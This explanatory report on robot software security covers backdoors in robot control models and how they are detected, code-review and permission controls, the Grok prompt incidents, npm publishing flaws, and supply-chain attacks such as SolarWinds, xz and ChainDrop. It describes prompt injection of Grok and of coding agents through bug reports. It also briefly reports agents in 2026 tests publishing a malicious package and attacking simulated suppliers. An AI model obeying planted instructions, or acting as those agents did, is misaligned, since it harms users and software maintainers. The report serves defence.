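| Language model that screens instructions for triggers (Li and colleagues) | 75.4% → 54.7% | Not compared |
| Protective text added to every instruction (Li and colleagues) | 75.4% → 0% | Fell to 0% |
| Rejecting movements that end over 0.1 m from the target, fixed-pose attack (An and colleagues) | 100% → 17.8% | 94.0% → 93.6% |
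| The same filter, small-error attack (An and colleagues) | 100% → 82.2% | 97.8% → 97.1% |

The rows use different models and definitions of success, so they shouldn't be ranked against each other. Further training on clean data left most of the backdoor in place. A maker would apply this defence without intending to when adapting a downloaded model to its own robot. The only defence that reduced attack success to zero also stopped the robot from working. The position filter did well against an attack that locks the arm in the wrong place, but it needs to know where the arm should finish, and it is nearly useless against an attack that makes the arm miss by a few centimetres.

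Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, propose cleaning the image before the model acts on it. Their method, Bera, looks for parts of the image that draw unusual attention inside the model, masks them and rebuilds the image without them. They report that this greatly reduces attack success and preserves normal performance, without retraining the model. It can't help against a trigger that isn't in the image, such as a starting pose combined with a code word.

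Other methods watch the robot's behaviour for anomalies. Syeda and Elmahallawy tested their backdoors against a program that flags unusual movements. It had flagged 96% to 98% of triggered inputs for an older backdoor, but only 1% to 18% for the two with an off switch. A check that scrambles the input to see whether the output stays constant missed both. Two other checks caught both backdoors on the first model. One compared the overall spread of movements with and without the trigger, and the other replayed the same triggered input to see whether the wrong movement came back. Both checks need inputs that contain the trigger, which a tester usually lacks. On OpenVLA, the comparison of movements also missed the backdoors.

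*TMT* (2026) describes a detector for more realistic conditions. The defender has trustworthy runs without the trigger and can inspect the model's internal values while the robot works, but has no example of the trigger and no clean copy of the model. The detector should raise an alarm soon after a trigger appears, and any normal run with even one alarm counts as a false rejection. This strict count makes sense for robots because frequent false alarms will soon tempt staff to switch the detector off. If a warehouse arm makes 2,000 runs a day and the detector wrongly stops 1% of them, staff face 20 false alarms a day.

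### What an acceptance test can establish

An acceptance test is the set of trials that a new version must pass before its maker or buyer puts it into use. For weights, the test usually measures how often the robot completes its normal tasks, which reveals little about a backdoor. In physical trials by Huang and colleagues, the clean model succeeded 62.5% of the time and the backdoored one 60%. A tester would need about 6,000 trials of each version to show reliably that two such rates differ, and would then know only that the new version was slightly worse, which has many innocent explanations.

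Very few trials are needed to detect the alteration when the trigger is present. On the Spatial suite, the altered OpenVLA-OFT failed about 90% of the time with the red mug in view, while the original failed about 3% of the time. The original would fail three times in a row less than once in 30,000 sets of three runs. Testers can therefore vary the scene widely. Testing 1,000 everyday objects, each upright, upside down and on its side, with three runs per position, would take 9,000 runs. That is practical in simulation and fewer than the 18,500 runs Zhao and colleagues used to evaluate a single altered model. Objects that resemble the trigger would also help reveal the alteration, because even an orange mug noticeably lowered success.

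A search like this has a good chance of finding a trigger that is a single common object. It would miss a trigger that combines a particular pose, an image pattern and a code word, because there are too many combinations to try. It could also miss a trigger that works on the physical robot but looks different in the simulator.

Some checks work without guessing the trigger. If the maker has a trusted copy of the weights, comparing the two files byte by byte will expose all 68 flipped bits in seconds, as long as the attacker changed the file and not just the copy in the robot's working memory. Checking a signature on the weight file detects changes made after release in the same way. Neither check helps with a backdoor added during training, because training is expected to change the weights and the maker may sign them without knowing about the backdoor.

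People can review trained weights by inspecting the training data. A reviewer could watch all 202 recordings for one of the PiPER arm's tasks in an afternoon, and would notice two in which the arm ignores its instruction and moves a blue cup. A poisoned recording in which the arm misses by a centimetre would be much harder to spot, and the insecure-code experiments show that identical content can have different effects depending on the request it answers. The record also has to cover the training method, which accounted for much of the 1% attack's strength.

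After any retraining, however narrow, the maker has reason to rerun the tests for every task, including those the update was not meant to change. A maker that starts from someone else's model can review its own demonstrations and training, but not the original training recordings, which it never received. Further training on clean data may not disable a backdoor already in the model.

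## Who may change the code, and who checks the change

Inspecting training recordings or comparing weight files protects a fleet only if nobody can release a change without those checks. That depends on the permissions the maker gives its staff, automated systems and the AI programs that now write much of its code.

### Controls before release

Makers keep code and settings in a repository, a shared store that records every version. Programmers usually edit a copy of the main version, called a branch, and then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge their edits into the main version. The maker builds its releases from the main version. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, is the best-known service for hosting repositories.

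If an employee of the wheeled robot's maker cuts the obstacle threshold from 1.0 metre to 0.10 through a login the whole team shares, the record will contain the change but not the name of the person who made it. Every person and program therefore needs an individual account. Under the rule of least privilege, each account gets only the rights its work requires. An engineer on the camera team could then propose a braking change but not merge it, and a thief who stole that engineer's password could not merge it either.

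When the main branch is protected, the server refuses direct edits to it and accepts only pull requests that meet set conditions, such as passing the tests and having a second person's approval. But if the settings let an approval stay valid after further edits, an employee can get approval for a threshold of 0.9 metres and change it to 0.10 before merging.

Separation of duties means giving the rights to write, approve and publish a change to different people. The table shows what a thief could do with a stolen account, assuming the system stops people from approving their own changes.

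| Rights on the account | What the thief can do |
| --- | --- |
| Write | Propose a bad change and hope the reviewer misses it |
| Approve | Let through a bad change that someone else proposed |
| Publish | Release a reviewed version too early, or release an old one again |
| Write and publish | Release unreviewed software, if the publishing system accepts files from outside the main branch |

An administrator who can switch these rules off effectively holds all the rights, so switching one off should also need a second person. Logs of who did what and when don't prevent a bad change, but they help staff find and undo it if administrators can't edit the logs and someone reads them in time. None of this stops a person who earns the rights first, like the contributor who spent more than two years gaining trust before hiding a backdoor in the xz compression tools in 2024.

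### Grok: two unapproved changes and three promises

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, is plain text on xAI's servers. An edit to it changes Grok's answers at once, without users installing anything.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes the first incident, in which an employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt in February 2025 to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. Users could read the prompt, and xAI removed the line after several of them pointed it out. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, but users caught the change only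 after one person had written and released it alone.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, another change directed Grok to give a set response on a political topic. Users who asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance got replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company did not say who made the change or how. An administrator may have switched off a rule, which would call for tighter control of administrators, or the review may not have been enforced by any server, which would call for a protected branch.

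xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok failed again. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on 7 July to code that feeds the bot added a set of old instructions to what it received. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler.

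The update ran for 16 hours. According to *groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's full account, the update went live at about 11 p.m., staff noticed bad answers the next morning, and xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. Even if staff noticed only at noon, the bot ran for another three hours, so the monitoring team, if it was in place, did not stop the failure quickly.

xAI also wrote that it tests each new model, and then the bot together with its prompt, before release. It did not say whether the July code update went through those tests. A review rule that covers only the prompt file misses other code that adds text to the prompt. A robot maker could make the same mistake by guarding the settings file while leaving unguarded a program that overwrites the settings at start-up.

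xAI kept its promise to publish prompts only in part. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the published history. He blamed a manual publishing process and suggested an automatic one. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts, including the one for the bot on X, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading systems. But Willison (2026) wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat systems, so it is unclear whether xAI had kept up the practice.

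A complete set of published prompts would still leave out the model weights. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its outputs in some other way.

Of xAI's promises, the extra checks on employees are the hardest for outsiders to judge. xAI did not call the July update unauthorised, so its failure does not show whether the checks worked.

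On the day xAI explained the July failure, Tesla announced an update that put Grok in its cars, according to *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*. Tesla said the assistant does not issue commands to the car. If a future assistant did, an edit to a prompt on a server could change how the cars behave without passing through the carmaker's review or signing.

### How much a second reviewer adds

If each reviewer misses 30% of bad changes and works independently of the others, then out of 100 bad changes, 30 get past one reviewer, 9 get past two (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), and about 3 get past three.

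Now suppose that both reviewers read the same automatic summary instead of the change itself, and the summary leaves out the dangerous line in 30 of the 100 cases. Both miss the same 30, so the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Real reviews probably fall between these extremes. If the summary hides the problem in 20 of 100 cases and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the other 80, one reviewer misses 30. Two reviewers miss about 21, and adding more reviewers who rely on that summary can't bring the number below 20. One person who reads the changed lines, or runs the robot at an obstacle, is more useful than several extra approvals.

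The calculation assumes honest mistakes. An attacker who knows which summary tool the reviewers use can write a change that the tool describes harmlessly.

### npm: publishing without the owner's permission

Reviewing changes to the main branch does little good if someone can publish code by another route. Several recent cases come from npm, GitHub's public registry of JavaScript packages. A robot's phone app or web console may contain many of these packages.

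Package maintainers used to publish with long-lived tokens, which work like passwords, so anyone who stole one could release a malicious version. After the Sha1-Hulud attack, npm cancelled those tokens in December 2025 and made sessions of about two hours the default, according to The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026). Developers can still create 90-day tokens that skip the second login step.

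npm also encourages Trusted Publishing, which requires no stored password. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository, and which workflow (an automated script) in it, may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for a credential that expires within minutes.

Researchers at Bloom Security found that this let outsiders publish versions of other people's packages without stealing anything. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the token, but npm checked only the repository's name. Suppose a maintainer authorises "acme/arm-driver" and later renames the account "acme-robotics", which makes the name "acme" available. An outsider registers it, creates a repository called "arm-driver", adds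 a workflow with the expected filename and runs it. GitHub correctly certifies that the request comes from "acme/arm-driver", and npm lets the outsider publish.

According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the attack worked only if the maintainer had set up Trusted Publishing but never released a version from that repository, because npm linked the permission to the permanent number after the first release. GitHub also blocks the reuse of some popular repository names. Bloom still counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Bloom tested the attack only on its own package, and nobody knows whether criminals used it.

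Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Under the fix, a new permission expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether the fix also protects maintainers who published before the change. Bloom says that npm's equivalent feature for GitLab, a rival of GitHub, has the same weakness.

In other cases the attacker did steal an account. On 1 June 2026 an attacker published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with code that steals passwords. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, traces the attack to one employee's compromised GitHub account, which the attacker used to bypass code review. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), the attacker put a fake release workflow on short-lived branches and never touched the protected main branch.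 npm accepted the releases because the publishing permission covered a workflow filename on any branch, so an account that could write to side branches could also publish.

Even a rule that allows publishing only from the main branch fails if one account controls that branch. In September 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account for the package dforge-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports that the attacker changed three lines so that any edit to the main branch started a release, then rewrote the workflow 14 minutes later to publish unattended. The malicious version was the latest one for just under 36 minutes. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, recommends an alert whenever someone changes what triggers a release, which in this case would have given the owner 14 minutes to react.

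GitHub had introduced a separate approval step, called "staged publishing", shortly before these two attacks, but package owners have to choose to use it. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) describes the step, which GitHub made generally available in May 2026. The workflow puts the finished package in a queue, and users can install it only after a maintainer approves it with a two-factor login (a password plus a second proof, such as a one-time code). This differs from a staged release, which sends an update to a few devices first. A package owner can limit Trusted Publishing to the queue, so a hijacked workflow could not release anything by itself.

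This separates the workflow from the person but does not require a second person, so an attacker can still trick a lone maintainer. The Hacker News reports that a fake email got a maintainer of the popular chalk package to hand over a login and a one-time code.

### AI as author and reviewer

AI now writes much of the code that these controls have to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The companies measure this themselves, and the figures don't show how closely anyone reads the code. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

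The best evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one firm that makes customer support software. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many as before.

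The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still got a human approval without a written comment.

Quality did not visibly fall. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet, though, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden downsides. A fault in customer support software is usually easier to fix than a fault in a robot's braking.

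The safety effect of replacing human review with AI review depends on how many bad changes the AI catches. The table applies He and colleagues' coverage figures to a hypothetical case in which human reviewers catch 70% of the bad changes they examine, AI and human reviewers make independent mistakes, and bad changes are as likely as others to be reviewed.

| Bad changes caught by the AI reviewer, of those it examines | Missed overall, old coverage | Missed overall, new coverage |
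| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 37% | 48% |
| 40% | 35% | 35% |
| 70% | 33% | 22% |

The new arrangement is better only if the AI reviewer catches more than about 40% of the bad changes it sees. If human approvals without a comment catch nothing, the threshold drops to about 22%, because human review was catching fewer bad changes. An AI reviewer could plausibly exceed either threshold for common programming errors. Neither threshold covers deliberate changes designed to look harmless.

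One argument for AI review is that a tool can check every change at any hour, including small ones that a busy colleague would approve unread. It can also help people review better. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. One participant described going to the line of code that a comment pointed to and reaching his own conclusion.

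The same figures also support the case against AI-assisted review. If four in five reviewers let AI guide their reading, and many use the same product, their mistakes are no longer independent and the 9% in the earlier example rises back towards 30%. The risk is greater when the same model wrote the code, because it may misunderstand a requirement when writing and again when reviewing.

AI tools may also make people less careful. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code wrote 67.5% of them, and projects approved their work faster and with less scrutiny than the work of core members. But a study by He and colleagues at their own company found that AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review when it compared work by the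 same author in the same month. Company rules may explain part of the difference.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the approver doesn't understand the change. They propose audits in which independent examiners question the people responsible for a piece of work, who must answer without AI help. If they can't explain the work, every release that depends on it stops until they can. If a quarter of a developer's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. The proposal is for AI companies, but a robot maker could adopt it for its braking and balance code, where a few audits a year would cover most of the critical parts. The audits would not catch a dishonest engineer who understands the code.

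### Text planted by outsiders

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this. In August 2026, users put false accusations against Elon Musk and calls for his assassination in their X profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the profiles, which it did in public, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. This is a mild case because the users openly asked for the text and Grok could do nothing beyond posting it.

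The same weakness can do more damage in a coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs commands. The agent reads bug reports, comments and the documentation of outside packages, all of which strangers can write. A bug report about a robot that stops too often could include an instruction to set the obstacle threshold to 0.10 metres. An agent that followed it would produce a tidy pull request under a legitimate account, and an AI reviewer that read the same bug report could accept the change as the requested fix.

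Attackers can also get in through outside packages. Help Net Security reports Bloom's estimate that coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing the package or its maintainer. Bloom sells security products, so the estimate deserves some caution. In Bloom's scenario, an agent installs a malicious package on the machine of someone who maintains a popular package. The attacker then uses that machine to push harmful code to everyone who uses the popular package.

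Least privilege limits the damage a fooled agent can do. If the agent has its own account, cannot approve or publish changes, and has no access to its owner's passwords, it can only propose a bad change. GitHub now applies part of this rule at npm, which refuses Trusted Publishing requests from workflows triggered by comments. Otherwise, a stranger's comment could set off a release.

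## How source code and outside components become a release

Reviewers read source code, but the finished file also depends on the build system, build scripts, outside components and the compiler (the program that translates source code into processor instructions). Anyone who controls one of these can change the file without touching the code the reviewers approved.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case of compiler tampering in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The altered compiler added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see the alteration. So he made the compiler also recognise its own source code and add both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Then he deleted them from the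 source. Anyone who compiled the clean compiler source with the altered compiler got another altered compiler, which kept adding the password.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can make an untrusted tool safe. A tampered compiler could recognise a robot's braking program and change its obstacle threshold from 1.0 metre to 0.10 metres in every build. Attackers rarely need such an elaborate attack, because the build system or an outside component is usually easier to reach.

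### SolarWinds: a file swapped during the build

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the company's build system and installed a program later named SUNSPOT. When an Orion build started, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. Before replacing the file, it checked that the original was the version it expected, because a mismatch could have caused an error that developers would notice. SolarWinds then signed the altered build with its genuine key.

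The intruders inserted the backdoor at the build step, after review and before signing. The company distributed the backdoored updates from March to June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed one, and the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, longer than many trial runs last. The security company FireEye found it in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network.

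### xz: a release that differed from the repository

The backdoor in xz, which most Linux systems include, entered one step earlier, when a maintainer packaged the source code for others to build. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had spent two years gaining trust, put the backdoor itself in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files that couldn't be read as text. The lines that unpacked it were only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that many Linux distributions build from. These archives routinely contain generated scripts that aren't in the repository, so the extra lines did not stand out.

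The script acted only during Debian or Red Hat package builds for ordinary PC processors. On some systems, the resulting library changed the program that handles remote logins, letting anyone with a particular private key run commands on the machine. The two bad versions were released on 24 February and 9 March 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March. By then, the backdoor had reached only test and development versions of a few distributions.

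### TeamPCP: from a security scanner to AI software

Makers write only part of the code they release. Open-source components make up about 80% of a typical program, according to an estimate by the software company Synopsys that Kalu and Davis cite. Build systems often download the newest version of each component automatically, so a malicious version can enter a release within minutes of being published.

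In 2026 a group called TeamPCP used this to move from one project to the next. It began with Trivy, a free Aqua Security program that scans software for known flaws and that many developers run in every build. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how the attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in late February and took a privileged token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the ones it had missed to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to move its version tags.

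A version tag is a label that points to one saved state of the code, and anyone with enough rights in the repository can point it to a different one. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on trivy-action, the script that runs Trivy in automated builds, and copied the author names and dates of the original versions. Builds that had used the same tag for years began to run the altered script, which collected passwords from the build machine and then ran the normal scan, so developers saw the results they expected.

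Aqua removed the malicious files about three hours after the attack began, but the attackers got back in and published two more malicious images (packaged copies ready to run) on 22 March. The name TeamPCP comes from a comment in the malware. Aqua notes that another group could have planted the comment, though the methods resemble TeamPCP's earlier attacks.

The first AI software affected was LiteLLM, which lets a program call many companies' language models through one interface. Its automated build ran Trivy as a security check. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company says it believes the attackers got its publishing credentials through this check. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, without changing LiteLLM's source code.

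LiteLLM states that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. But according to a timeline by the security company Integrity360 (2026), PyPI blocked the project at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload, and LiteLLM warns everyone who installed the package before 16:00. Researchers at FutureSearch noticed the attack only because a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until their machine crashed.

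In May another wave began with TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web pages. The attackers got TanStack's own release process to publish their malware. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), a workflow ran code that an outsider had submitted, that code left poisoned files in a storage area that the release workflow also used, and the attackers then read the release workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that 42 packages were compromised and that Socket, a security company, suspects TeamPCP.

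The malware then spread to at least 169 packages by 12 May, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). These included the libraries that programs use to call models from the French company Mistral, and guardrails-ai, a toolkit for checking language model output. The same group had earlier attacked Lightning, a toolkit for training neural networks.

OpenAI found the malware on two employees' devices. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware accessed some of the company's internal source code repositories and took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence of altered software, but still replaced the certificates that identify its Mac apps as genuine and told users to update by 12 June. A separate attack in March, on the JavaScript package axios, came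 closer to the signing step. The blog Adventures in Nodeland reports that the compromised version reached the pipeline where OpenAI signs its Mac apps. Malware there might steal a signing key or get its own files signed.

### ChainDrop: malware with a genuine record of origin

On 4 August 2026, an attacker started a worm that researchers call ChainDrop. The attacker had taken over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a small JavaScript storage library. The library had over 600 million downloads in the previous month, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026).

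The attacker put the malware into keyv's repository and released it through the normal workflow. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, notes that the malicious version therefore had valid signed provenance, the record of who built a file, from what and how. The record was accurate because the usual workflow had built the file from the usual repository. Microsoft (2026) found that a similar attack on the AsyncAPI project in July also produced packages with valid provenance from unauthorised commits.

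When a developer installs an infected package, a command runs before the installation finishes, downloads a legitimate program and uses it to run the malware. The malware searches the machine for credentials, including those for AI tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If it finds an npm token that can publish without a second login step, it downloads every package the token's account controls, adds two files and one line of settings to each, raises its version number and publishes it. The packages still work, so their users have little reason to inspect them.

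CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory, counted more than 1,300 malicious package versions by 6 August. Integrity360 (2026) counted 2,251 across 452 packages, which together have about 2 billion downloads a month. The download figure reflects the packages' overall popularity, not how many people installed a malicious version. Unit 42 saw the worm run in ten separate environments.

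The worm also plants settings files for VS Code, a code editor, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that opening an infected project can restart the worm. In the copy that Unit 42 analysed, only the VS Code route worked. Integrity360 names six affected organisations, including the delivery company Deliveroo, none of which makes robots. Robot makers could still be exposed through the npm packages in their apps.

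AI agents have also carried out attacks of this kind. During tests in 2026, agents published a malicious package to a public registry in one case and attacked simulated software suppliers in others.

### Component lists and pinned versions

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists every component in a release, with its version and usually its hash. A maker with an SBOM for every release could look up in minutes which robots contain a bad version. This is useful because a component can be installed without anyone choosing it, as when some people received LiteLLM because another package they had installed depended on it. An SBOM would not have stopped any of these attacks, because the malicious versions would have appeared on the list under their real names.

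Pinning means fixing which version of a component a build may use. A build that accepts any LiteLLM version from 1.82 upwards would have taken the malicious 1.82.8, while a build pinned to 1.82.6 would not. LiteLLM's official Docker image avoided the malicious version because its build used pinned versions. But pinning to a version tag did not protect Trivy's users, because the tag was changed to point to different code. They needed to pin the hash of the exact code, as Aqua now recommends.

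A pinned build doesn't pick up security fixes either, so somebody has to move the pin from time to time. Elastic advises waiting before adopting a new version. The length of the wait matters:

| Attack | Time from first malicious release to discovery or removal | Would a one-week wait have avoided it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| keyv (ChainDrop), 2026 | Less than a day | Yes |
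| Trivy images, 2026 | About 3 days | Yes |
| xz, 2024 | 34 days | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | More than 8 months | No |

The Trivy figure comes from Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), which warns anyone who downloaded certain images between 19 and 23 March. If everyone waited, nobody would find attacks like the one on LiteLLM, which came to light because someone installed the package. Elastic's alert for keyv, however, came from a program that monitors new packages, and such programs don't depend on users installing them early. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so a maker needs a way to make exceptions.

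### Isolated builds, SLSA and in-toto

An isolated build runs on a fresh machine that the maker discards after one job. The machine can download only approved components, has no other network access and holds only the passwords it needs. Isolation would have greatly reduced the damage from the Trivy attack, because the altered script would have found few credentials to steal and no way to send them out. Aqua's commercial products were unaffected partly because Aqua builds them on separate systems with separate credentials, and partly because it adds new Trivy code to them late, after a security review. Fresh machines would also have made SolarWinds harder to attack, unless the intruders had altered the template for those machines. They would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which arrived inside an approved component.

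Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard that grades how well a build protects its provenance record. This record lists the repository, the exact source version, the build process and the hash of the finished file.

| SLSA build level | Requirement | Attack it would have stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The build produces a provenance record | None, because an attacker could write a false one |
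| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | LiteLLM and axios |
| 3 | Builds cannot affect one another, and build steps cannot reach the key that signs the record | TanStack, at the poisoned storage area |

Level 2 helps only if the recipient checks the provenance record and refuses files without one. The malicious axios version had no such record, which StepSecurity (2026) calls the telltale sign. The LiteLLM attackers uploaded directly to PyPI, outside any build service. A provenance check would also reject the packages that ChainDrop infected using stolen tokens, but it would not reject keyv, because keyv's release went through the real build service.

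ChainDrop's code also contains a more troubling routine that targets the search software OpenSearch. It requests the project's own publishing credential from the build service, adds a malicious component, and produces a valid signed provenance record for the result. Unit 42 did not see this routine run. Unit 42 advises checking which workflow built a package, because the signature is valid even if that workflow runs an attacker's code.

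A separate SLSA track grades how well a project protects its source, and its highest level requires approval by two people. In the keyv attack, a second approver whom the attacker did not control would have helped more than any build level.

in-toto, an open standard for supply-chain records, covers the whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that states the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files must pass unchanged from one to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out. Suppose the review step ends with a braking file whose hash begins 7c1, and the build record lists that file with a hash beginning e09. The checker rejects the release, because someone changed the file in between.

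For xz, a plan could have required every file in the release archive to match the repository or come from a known generating tool. The altered script would have failed both conditions. However, Jia Tan was a maintainer and could have signed a false record, so an independent machine would have had to make the archive. For SolarWinds, the result would have depended on when the build system computed its hashes. If it did so before SUNSPOT swapped the file, the records would have matched the original file. Malware controlling the build machine could also have falsified the records.

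### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build gives identical bytes when someone else repeats it from the same inputs. A second party can then rebuild a release on a separate machine and compare hashes, so nobody has to trust the first machine. Most programs don't build this way by default, because the build inserts the date or folder names, or adds files in a varying order. Developers have to remove these differences or record the settings that cause them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites a figure that more than 96% of the packages in Debian 12, a version of Linux, came out identical in continuous rebuild tests on PC processors.

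Rebuilding the software on a clean machine would very probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the resulting file would not have contained the backdoor. Customers could not have done this because the source code was private. SolarWinds later began building its software in parallel in separate environments and comparing the results. After LiteLLM was attacked, it did a simpler check that the two malicious versions would have failed. It compared 40 earlier packages and images with the corresponding code in its repository and found that all of them matched.

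A rebuild of xz from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, but a rebuild from the repository would have lacked it. A rebuild of keyv would have matched the malicious release because the malware was in the source.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out in detail how to detect even a compiler like Thompson's. Suppose a maker suspects compiler A and compiles A's source code with an unrelated compiler, T. The resulting compiler should behave like A, though its bytes differ because T translates differently. The maker then uses it to compile A's source code again. If A has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the second result is identical to the maker's original copy of A. To escape detection, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in the same way.

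### Compressed models that nobody else can rebuild

Model weights also go through a build before a robot runs them. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, and users compress them to about 4 bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. This step, called quantisation, replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores a scale for each block of weights. The program multiplies each number by its block's scale to get an approximate weight back.

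Tiny differences in the scale can change the stored numbers. A weight of 0.45 divided by a scale of 0.0999 is 4.505, which rounds to 5. Divided by 0.1001, it is 4.496, which rounds to 4. The compression program searches for a good scale, and its arithmetic can vary between computers. Some builds of the program round after a multiplication and again after the following addition, while others combine the two and round once. The same weights can therefore produce two files with different hashes even if nobody has tampered with either.

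Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of compressed models in GGUF, a common file format, on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For 148, an outsider could get both the original weights and any calibration data, the statistics the compression software uses to identify which weights matter most. Only 19 named the release of that software, and none recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. By this measure, none of the 198 gave an outsider enough information to rebuild the file exactly. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so the result doesn't show that anyone tampered with the files or hid anything.

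The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. With only the published information, they could not reproduce any file in the popular 4-bit version. They then added two missing settings: how the compiler rounds and, for some models, how many bits each part of the model gets. With these, seven of the eight files matched on PC processors and five of eight on arm64, the type of processor in many phones and robots. A file from an older software release still did not match. Eight files are too few to estimate how many of the 198 an outsider could rebuild by trying likely settings. One compiler setting gave identical files on every platform tested and made the model's text predictions only 0.06% worse on a standard measure, but the compression software does not use it by default.

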